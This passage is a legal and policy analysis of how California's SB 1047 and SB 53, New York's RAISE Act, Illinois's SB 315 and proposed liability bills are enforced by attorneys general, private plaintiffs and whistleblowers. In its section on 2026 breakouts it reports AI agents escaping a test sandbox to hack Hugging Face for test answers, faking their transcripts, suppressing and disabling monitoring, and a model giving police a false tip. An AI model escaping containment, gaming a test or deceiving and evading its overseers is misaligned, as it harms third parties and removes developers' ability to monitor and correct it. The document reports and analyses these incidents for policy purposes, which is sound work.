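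The legislature adopted part of this in August by limiting penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the bill's supporters presented the change as a response to worries about "premature enforcement". The legislature also eliminated the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have written guidance and advised the attorney general about possible violations. It replaced a certification under penalty of perjury with a signed statement of compliance. The July text had banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause a critical harm, and the August text changed "can" to "will".

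The same amendments loosened the rule on injunctions by dropping the July text's requirement of harm or an imminent threat before a judge could order a shutdown. In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) noted that the attorney general "retains broad authority to enforce the entire bill via injunctive relief". It called this "a vector for overreach" but concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

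So in July the attorney general could fine a developer before any harm occurred but could not sue to stop it, and by the end of August the attorney general could sue but no longer fine. The drafters may have thought the condition unnecessary once they had removed the list of drastic orders, such as deleting a model. The August amendments were therefore only partly a retreat from early enforcement, though supporters described them as one. Only the attorney general could bring a suit to block, so a developer that settled would not have faced a series of new plaintiffs, as the port of Oakland did.

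### SB 53 drops the release ban

Newsom's veto message mostly criticized SB 1047 for regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He then convened a group of experts, whose report recommended an approach based on transparency.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) follows that approach. It requires a large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The developer chooses what to promise in the framework and must then keep those promises.

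Under Section 22757.15, a developer can face a penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance, fails to report a safety incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover it.

A developer that skips a promised test would owe up to $1 million under SB 53, even if the model harmed nobody. Under SB 1047, the same developer would have owed nothing for a harmless violation and up to $20 million for a harmful one. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, so lawyers will probably argue about whether a company that skips the same test for five models has broken the law once or five times.

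The legislature weakened the bill considerably before passing it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments meant to satisfy opponents cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold matters because the penalty clause covers only large developers. Frontier developers with less revenue must still publish a basic report about each new model, report safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they owe no penalty under the act if they ignore these duties.

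SB 53 does not ban the release of a dangerous model, and its enforcement clause does not provide for injunctions. The four violations in the bill are close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024 as the proper limits of enforcement before harm occurs. Anthropic supported SB 53, but the bill leaves out the other half of the company's proposal, which would have strengthened liability after a catastrophe.

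### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's percentage-based penalties would have come to the same amounts for a model at that bill's $100 million threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the RAISE Act's limits down to $1 million and $3 million before signing it that December. The law takes effect in January 2027.

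Illinois's SB 315 sets the same limits as the amended RAISE Act. It also requires annual audits from 2028, an idea California included in SB 1047 but removed from SB 53. Audits make an attorney general's job easier because an outside auditor has already looked for violations and recorded them. An amendment to SB 315 rules out private suits.

| Bill | Who may sue over the safety rules | Maximum civil penalty | Private suits over a breach |
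|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Attorney general | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent; requires harm or imminent threat | No private right created or expressly denied; other legal remedies preserved |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No private right created or expressly denied; other legal remedies preserved |
| RAISE Act (New York, in force January 2027) | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Expressly denied |
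| SB 315 (Illinois) | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Expressly denied |

SB 1047 would have allowed a $100 million penalty for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train, a hundred times the $1 million limit in the other three laws.

### Employees can sue over retaliation

Both California bills allow one kind of private lawsuit, by employees whom a developer punishes for reporting a danger. SB 53 put these rules in the state's Labor Code, separate from the rest of the act, so the clause that reserves penalties for the attorney general doesn't affect them.

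Suppose a tester on a developer's biosecurity team discovers that the company skipped a test it had promised in its framework. The tester reports this to the attorney general and loses their job a month later. SB 53 protects the tester if they had reasonable cause to believe either that the company had broken the act or that its work posed a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The same protection applies to reports made to a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to journalists.

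In court, the tester first has to show that the report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the tester anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is demanding because the company usually has the personnel records, while the tester usually has to guess at its motives. If the tester wins, the judge can make the company pay the tester's lawyer.

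The tester can also ask for a temporary injunction, such as an order to give them their job back while the case continues. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider whether refusing would scare other employees into silence. An appeal does not pause the order. This makes the remedy unusually strong, because a company can normally delay an order to rehire someone by appealing.

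The injunction protects the tester's job, but nothing in the suit lets the tester stop the model. The judge only has to decide whether the tester had good reason to think the company skipped the test, not whether it did. Such suits help enforce the safety rules indirectly, by making employees more willing to tell the attorney general what they know.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would have protected many more people, including contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Anthropic had complained that the July draft's rules for contractors could apply to anyone from data labelers to food vendors, and the legislature left contractors out of the final SB 53. An engineer outside the risk team can still rely on California's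 general whistleblower law after reporting a violation of the act. But that law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, so an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no rule has less protection.

### Could someone else use an SB 53 violation in court?

SB 53 gives nobody but the attorney general a right to sue. California courts infer a private right of action only when the legislature clearly intended one, and reserving a statute's penalties for the attorney general suggests that it did not. Two older parts of California law might still let a private plaintiff rely on a violation of SB 53 in a lawsuit. The legislature left room for this by adding that the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". SB 1047 had the same language.

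California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Courts interpret "unlawful" to include violations of almost any other law, even one that private parties cannot enforce directly. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal law against such sales gave the company no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the same court let customers base a claim on a federal bank disclosure law, even though Congress had repealed the right of private parties to sue under it.

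A developer would reply that the legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce SB 53, but the plaintiff seems to have the better argument. The word "only" appears in a sentence about civil penalties, which private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law cannot collect anyway. They can get an injunction and restitution, meaning the return of money the defendant took from them. When the legislature wanted to close this route in California's consumer privacy law, it provided that nothing in that law can serve as the basis for a private right of action under any other law. SB 53 has no similar sentence.

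Standing is a much bigger obstacle. Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public, and some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over trivial violations and then offering to settle. The abundance writers complain about the same kind of leverage in CEQA cases. Voters responded with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the violation, so a Californian who is merely afraid of a new model cannot sue.

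A paying customer might be able to enforce a frontier AI safety bill by suing the developer. For example, a hospital might subscribe to a model because the developer promised certain security tests in its published framework, then learn that the developer never ran them. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had standing to sue, since they would not otherwise have bought them. The hospital could make a similar argument, but it would have to show that it relied on the promise. Few customers read a frontier AI framework before subscribing, so most would have trouble proving reliance.

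If the hospital won, the judge could order a refund and tell the developer to correct its statements or follow its framework. Whether the judge could also halt a release would depend on what the developer had promised. SB 53 requires a report about a new model at or before release, but a developer that had failed to publish one could do so within days. But if the framework commits the developer not to release a model until certain safeguards are in place, a judge enforcing that promise might have to stop the release. This is the closest SB 53 comes to letting a private suit block a release, and it gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

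SB 1047 would have made the combination more powerful. Its release ban would have applied regardless of what the developer had promised, so a customer who had lost money because of a dangerous model could have asked a judge to take it off the market. But Proposition 64 would probably have kept most private plaintiffs out of court until the model was released, because it is hard to see how anyone could have lost money because of it before then.

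The Unfair Competition Law may also let public officials other than the attorney general act on violations of SB 53. District attorneys and the city attorneys of the largest cities can sue under the Unfair Competition Law for injunctions and for civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. San Francisco's city attorney, for example, could argue that a developer that ignores its framework is engaging in an unlawful business practice. The attorney general could use the same law to seek an injunction, which SB 53 doesn't mention, or to pursue the smaller developers that SB 53's penalty clause omits. SB 53 preempts local rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025, but it doesn't stop cities from suing under an existing state law.

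A person injured by a model can bring an ordinary negligence claim without relying on SB 53. The Senate Judiciary Committee listed the relevant rule, section 1714 of California's Civil Code, as existing law when it considered SB 1047. The injured person might use an SB 53 violation to show that the developer was negligent.

Under California's Evidence Code, courts presume that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, the injury came from the kind of event the statute was meant to prevent, and the injured person belongs to the group the statute was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

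The second and third conditions are hard to meet under SB 53. A late incident report rarely injures anyone, although skipping a promised safeguard could. The act is also aimed at catastrophes. If a model gives one person dangerous medical advice, the developer will argue that the legislature was concerned with weapons and cyberattacks that hurt more than 50 people, and a judge would probably agree. The presumption is most useful to victims of a disaster, if they can show that the developer broke its own framework and thereby caused the harm.

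Even without the presumption, the framework is useful evidence. California courts have long let juries consider a company's own safety rules when deciding what care was reasonable. A developer that published a precaution and then ignored it will have trouble arguing that nobody could have expected it to take that precaution. Other evidence will be harder to get because SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of the risks from internal use, and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law. A plaintiff would have to file suit first and then demand the company's copies.

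SB 1047 would have helped injured people more than SB 53 does. It would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, while SB 53 mainly requires them to disclose their plans and follow them. An early draft of SB 1047 would also have required the new state office to prepare model jury instructions for suits by people injured by a model's hazardous capabilities. The drafters evidently expected private tort suits alongside the attorney general's. Anthropic read the final bill this way too, and praised it for tying a company's liability to the quality of its protocol.

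New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 expressly deny a private right of action, which makes the indirect routes harder. A negligence suit is still not a suit under either one, so a plaintiff could try to show the jury that the developer had broken the statute. The developer would object that this lets private people enforce a law that the legislature reserved for the state. A judge could accept that objection and refuse to presume carelessness from the violation, but still admit the developer's broken promise as ordinary evidence. Illinois legislators have also considered a separate bill, SB 3444, that would protect some developers from liability if they followed certain safety rules.

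## Does enforcement by an attorney general alone deter?

A company has a financial reason to obey a safety law only if the expected penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain, or *pF* ≥ *G*, where *p* is the chance that the company pays a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is the gain. The economist Gary Becker made this condition standard in 1968. Only the attorney general can collect penalties under the California, New York and Illinois laws, so *p* depends on what one office in each state can find out and how often it sues.

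### The penalty against the gain

If a developer spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model and then skipped a safety test it had promised to run, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation. SB 53 allows up to $1 million. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every eight minutes, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). If New York and Illinois each also collected $1 million for the same lapse, the three penalties would total about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

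Suppose the test would have delayed the release by a week, and the delay would have cost a company of Anthropic's size 1 percent of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. Under SB 53, the company saves $12 million by skipping the test, even if the state always catches it. Under SB 1047, a $100 million penalty would have outweighed the savings once the chance of paying it exceeded about 13 percent.

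That comparison makes SB 1047's penalties look stronger than they were, because the final bill allowed them only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. If skipping the test had a 1 in 100 chance of causing either, the expected penalty would have been at most $1 million, the same as SB 53's maximum. For a violation that was probably harmless, SB 1047's advantage was the injunction. If a judge held back the model until the developer ran the test, the developer would lose the week's head start, so *G* would fall to about zero and the size of the fine would hardly matter.

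Developers also face consequences that the formula leaves out. Penalties can add up over repeated violations. A developer under investigation has to pay lawyers and use executives' time even if the state never brings a case, and the documents the investigation uncovers can help other people sue. Customers and investors may also lose confidence in a company that the state accuses of lying about safety.

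The effect of reputation is hard to judge. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". SB 53 may have played some part, since it requires a developer to follow its own framework, but fear of a $1 million penalty can hardly explain the pause. A more likely reason is that OpenAI's models had hacked another company the month before. OpenAI had a reputation to protect before the hack too, and that hadn't been enough to make it adopt the safeguards.

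### The first complaint under SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the first prominent accusation came within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model so capable at hacking, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI read the framework more narrowly and called its wording ambiguous. The group replied that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

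The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law. There is no public record of a suit or penalty over the model since then. The office may have looked into the complaint quietly and found nothing, but this kind of violation is also unattractive to prosecute. The state would have to prove what a company meant by a document it wrote for itself, and could collect at most $1 million per violation.

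### Did developers have to report the 2026 breakouts?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, revealed that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions on its systems, according to KQED. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own AI. OpenAI had been giving its models a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, but the models got out and tried to steal the answers. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it began.

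Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute also disclosed similar containment failures that summer, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Later disclosures included a case in which an Anthropic model gave the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

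| Reportable incident | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or theft or alteration of them, causing death or injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
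| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Snow's answer is plainly right about the first three but doubtful about the fourth. Some of the agents faked their own transcripts, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. And an autonomous attack on a real company by hundreds of agents, which the developer failed to notice, seems like decent evidence of increased catastrophic risk. A developer could still argue that an attack to get a test's answers is weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties. LawAI calls the duty to report "far from clear", and notes that New York and Illinois define the term identically, so their laws have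 the same gap.

SB 53 requires reports only about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the breach exceeded that threshold. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

A later disclosure fits the fourth category better. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, OpenAI can't say it was running a test designed to elicit the behavior. The public doesn't know whether OpenAI filed a report, because the state keeps those reports confidential.

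Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener says Newsom should have signed SB 1047. Wiener has a good case on this point. SB 1047 would have required developers to tell the attorney general within 72 hours about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request.

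Even a report that reaches the state may not reveal much. A developer only has to give the date, briefly explain what happened and why the law covers it, and state whether the model was in internal use. LawAI points out that the emergency office can't order a technical investigation or demand a follow-up. LaRoche (2026) adds in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws don't specify what evidence a developer must keep.

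These gaps lower *p*, because an attorney general can't penalize a violation that stays hidden. Newsom has since ordered state agencies to recommend a broader definition of a reportable incident. LawAI wants developers to report observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. That would be an improvement, because developers would no longer decide whether an event showed "materially increased" risk. OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, now wants the law to also require monitoring during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

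### The attorney general sues under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta served a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued OpenAI on November 16.

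The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and an 1872 statute on public nuisances (conditions that endanger the public at large), but not SB 53. Yet Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards, which is close to what SB 53 prohibits. A violation of SB 53 could still enter the case as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

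Bonta probably relies on the older laws because of what a court can order under them. According to Boone, he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53's penalty clause provides for neither. An order to give up profits would also change the deterrence calculation, because it would take away *G*, however large it is. But the case is only weeks old, and a judge may well doubt that a company's internal testing is a public nuisance, or that anyone can tell which profits came from it. OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

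Other states have also turned to general law. At least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT to children and vulnerable adults. Florida's suit, filed on June 1, 2026, combines consumer protection, negligence, strict liability, fraud and nuisance claims, and asks for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Attorneys general are clearly willing to sue AI companies, but they have mostly done so after somebody was hurt or hacked, and a safety law is supposed to work earlier than that.

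The attorney general is not entirely alone. In November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over the breakouts, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general until January, is one of the lawyers who signed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The nonprofits will have to show that they lost money or property, which Bonta doesn't have to do.

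### Eight lawyers and a subpoena

Bonta's complaint against OpenAI lists eight other lawyers from his office. The full team is larger, and the state can hire outside experts, but such a case requires people who can read an AI agent's logs and judge whether a sandbox was badly built. Most people with those skills work for developers, at salaries no state will match.

The larger difficulty is getting the logs. Bonta says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to Bonta it refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Either way, the state was still arguing over basic facts four months after the most widely publicized AI accident so far.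 It would have far less evidence if a developer skipped a test without disclosing it.

New York is trying to build expertise before it needs to sue. Its attorney general has a new AI unit, and the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, is getting an office that will receive incident reports under the RAISE Act. A financial regulator is a sensible choice because it is used to supervising the same companies year after year and handling their confidential records. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry safety reports between states. Illinois has instead put its emergency management agency in charge, in consultation with the attorney general. Legislators can also make developers pay for the expertise, and KPMG's comparison of the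 three laws describes a fee that charges large developers a pro rata share of the state's costs. The RAISE Act isn't in force yet, so nobody knows whether New York's arrangement will catch more violations.

### What an attorney general gains from a case

Voters elect the attorneys general of all three states. An elected official gains much more from suing a famous company after an alarming accident than from spending a year on a missed test that hurt nobody. California's record so far is consistent with this. The Midas Project's complaint in February has led to no public action, while the July hack led to a lawsuit in four months. But two cases can't establish a pattern, and the hack was far more serious.

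An attorney general may also hesitate to hurt a local industry. In his complaint against OpenAI, Bonta praises California as a global hub for AI research while accusing the company of endangering the public. But Bonta told an interviewer in September that his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*), and he later sued OpenAI.

States also face pressure from Washington. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Congress could go further by preempting the state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered one such bill, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its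 sweeping preemption would leave the country worse off.

The threat of federal preemption can weaken deterrence even if Congress never passes it. A lawsuit against a large developer can take years, so an attorney general has less reason to start one under a state statute that Congress may preempt before the verdict, and the developer has more reason to delay. General consumer protection law is probably a safer basis for a suit, because Congress would find it harder to preempt without affecting every other industry.

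### Verification and the single enforcer

The most common criticism of SB 53 is that nobody checks what developers report. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, faults the law for this and for giving the government no power to act quickly if a catastrophe is imminent. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate — and a bipartisan solution* criticizes all three state laws for leaving developers "grading their own homework" and proposes independent safety tests of the models themselves.

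Defenders reply that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the conservative American Enterprise Institute, covers all three laws and credits them with holding developers to their safety commitments. It calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Under this approach, developers design their own precautions and disclose them, and government bodies check the claims.

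So far California has relied much more on trust than on verification. Ziosi and colleagues concede that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. The legislature began to respond in early September, when it passed a law on "independent verification organizations" that can test frontier models before release, according to *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (Albergotti, 2026).

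The case for leaving enforcement to one official is stronger than the case for leaving developers unchecked. An attorney general can weigh the harm a lawsuit would do to the public as well as what it might win, whereas a neighbor suing under CEQA has no reason to care about the housing shortage. The California Attorney General's Office joined the suit against the Lake County resort over wildfire evacuation, but Bonta also sponsored two bills to speed up home building, one of them meant to prevent disputes that delay construction, as the office announced in October 2025.

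A single enforcer can also settle a case for good, and voters can remove one who sues recklessly. Voters will find it much harder to notice an enforcer who does too little, because a skipped test leaves no victim to complain. Independent verification would help by giving evidence to the attorney general, and to the public if the results are published. But it raises only *p*, and even if every violation were detected and prosecuted, the developer that skipped its test would still be $12 million ahead under SB 53.

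## Which AI bills would let private people sue?

Private lawsuits could reach developers that an attorney general ignores, and could cost them far more than the $1 million penalty in SB 53. The frontier safety laws either bar such suits or don't address them, but many other AI bills would allow them. Most of these bills concern everyday harm, such as a chatbot giving a teenager dangerous advice, and require the plaintiff to show an injury. Most of the dispute is over a smaller group of bills that would let people collect a fixed sum for each violation.

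### Bills that require an injury

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. A company running one must tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, follow a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, and, every three hours, remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because the company broke these rules can sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

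The $1,000 minimum helps a plaintiff whose injury is real but hard to value in dollars, such as a child's distress. A user who merely notices a missing disclosure shouldn't be able to collect it, though that depends largely on how broadly judges define an injury.

The broadest federal bill, from Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would let victims sue AI companies. In the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley asks why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but not the maker of a defective AI. Some courts already allow such suits to proceed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a judge allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot.

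The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would let people sue AI developers under federal law. A plaintiff would have to prove that the developer designed the system carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings, broke an express promise about the system, or sold it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. A developer that sold a system in that condition would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care". The plaintiff would also have to prove that the developer's failure or the defect caused harm, which includes physical injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and serious emotional distress.

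Suppose a medical chatbot tells a patient to double a drug dose, and the patient ends up in the hospital. To show careless design, the patient would ordinarily have to prove that a reasonable alternative, such as checking doses against published limits, would have reduced the risk. The bill states this requirement for claims of careless design but not for claims of a dangerous defect. The patient's lawyer would therefore argue that a defect claim needs no proof of a safer design, and the developer would argue that no court can call a design defective without that proof.

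The act also treats a product as defective if it violates an applicable product safety law, at least for the risks that law addresses. An injured person might argue that violating SB 53 makes a product defective. The developer would answer that SB 53 regulates how companies behave and isn't a product safety law, which is probably the better reading.

Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general could sue under the act for damages and injunctions. Only the U.S. attorney general could collect civil penalties. The titles of the act's main sections refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the clause on who may sue doesn't list businesses, so a company in Hugging Face's position might have no claim.

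Because a plaintiff has to prove harm first, someone who only fears harm from a new model could not get an injunction. After the first injury, though, an injunction could force changes to the product for everyone who uses it. Plaintiffs would have four years to sue from the time they discover, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The bill will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it before then.

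MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois, New York and other states that would treat AI as a product that can be defective. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) covers a federal discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, which would make developers liable if they failed to take care to prevent foreseeable harm.

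### The bills that followed the 2026 hacks

The breakouts of 2026 raised a problem that chatbot bills hadn't dealt with, because the victims weren't customers. Hugging Face had not bought or used the models that attacked it. The main federal hacking law lets victims sue, but they must prove intent, which is hard when an AI agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that no one might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

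Hawley held a hearing on these attacks on September 30, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he wants to make AI companies liable for reckless design and their users liable for reckless deployment, and to make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced the bill. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The sponsors have been much less clear about who could sue than about who should be liable.

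A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

That would make a large difference to a company in Hugging Face's position. To win a negligence suit against OpenAI, Hugging Face would have to show what was wrong with the sandbox, using internal records that even California's attorney general has struggled to get. If OpenAI were liable however careful it had been, Hugging Face would mainly have to prove that OpenAI's agents broke in, which OpenAI has admitted, and what the damage cost.

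These proposals would all cover catastrophes as well as smaller harms. If an AI agent shut down a hospital network, injured patients could bring the same claim as the victim of a small hack. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the day Trahan released the draft, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a separate plan for "catastrophic" risks.

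The White House also supports liability, at least in principle. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But the legal experts interviewed for the article doubted that existing law is strong enough, and few precedents establish how careful a developer must be or how to divide blame between the developer and the business using its model. A politician can therefore support liability under existing law and still oppose every bill that would make these cases easier to win.

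Trahan's draft may find more support in Congress next year. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), citing Reuters, lists company liability among the subjects of the AI bills they are preparing.

### Europe chose product liability

The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to personal property, and the loss of personal data files.

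Proving a defect in an AI model is hard for someone who can't see how it works. The directive lets a judge order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the judge presumes that the product was defective. A judge can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the plaintiff shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. In the medical chatbot example, the patient would still have to show that the advice probably caused the injury, but wouldn't have to reconstruct how the model produced that advice.

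The directive is narrower than the American bills in other ways. It offers compensation but not injunctions, and only individuals can claim, so a hacked company can't use it. Developers can also usually defend themselves by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. That defense could matter a great deal for AI, since developers often find out what a model can do only after releasing it.

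The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped plaintiffs get evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's breach of its duties had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Europeans whose claims fall outside the product directive, such as people denied a job by a biased hiring system, must rely mostly on national law.

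### A fixed sum for each violation

A New Jersey proposal would set damages at $5,000 per violation. A company that violated it once for each of 100,000 users would owe $500 million, regardless of what the users had lost. Illinois has had a similar law since 2008 for biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans, and both sides of the AI debate often refer to it.

| Bill or law | Who may sue | Remedy | Status | Kind of harm |
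|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | People injured by a violation | Injunction; actual damages or $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026 | Everyday |
| AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate) | Injured individuals and classes; attorneys general | Damages; injunction | Pending | Any size |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (U.S. Senate) | Plaintiffs less clear than defendants | Civil and criminal liability | Pending | Hacking, of any size |
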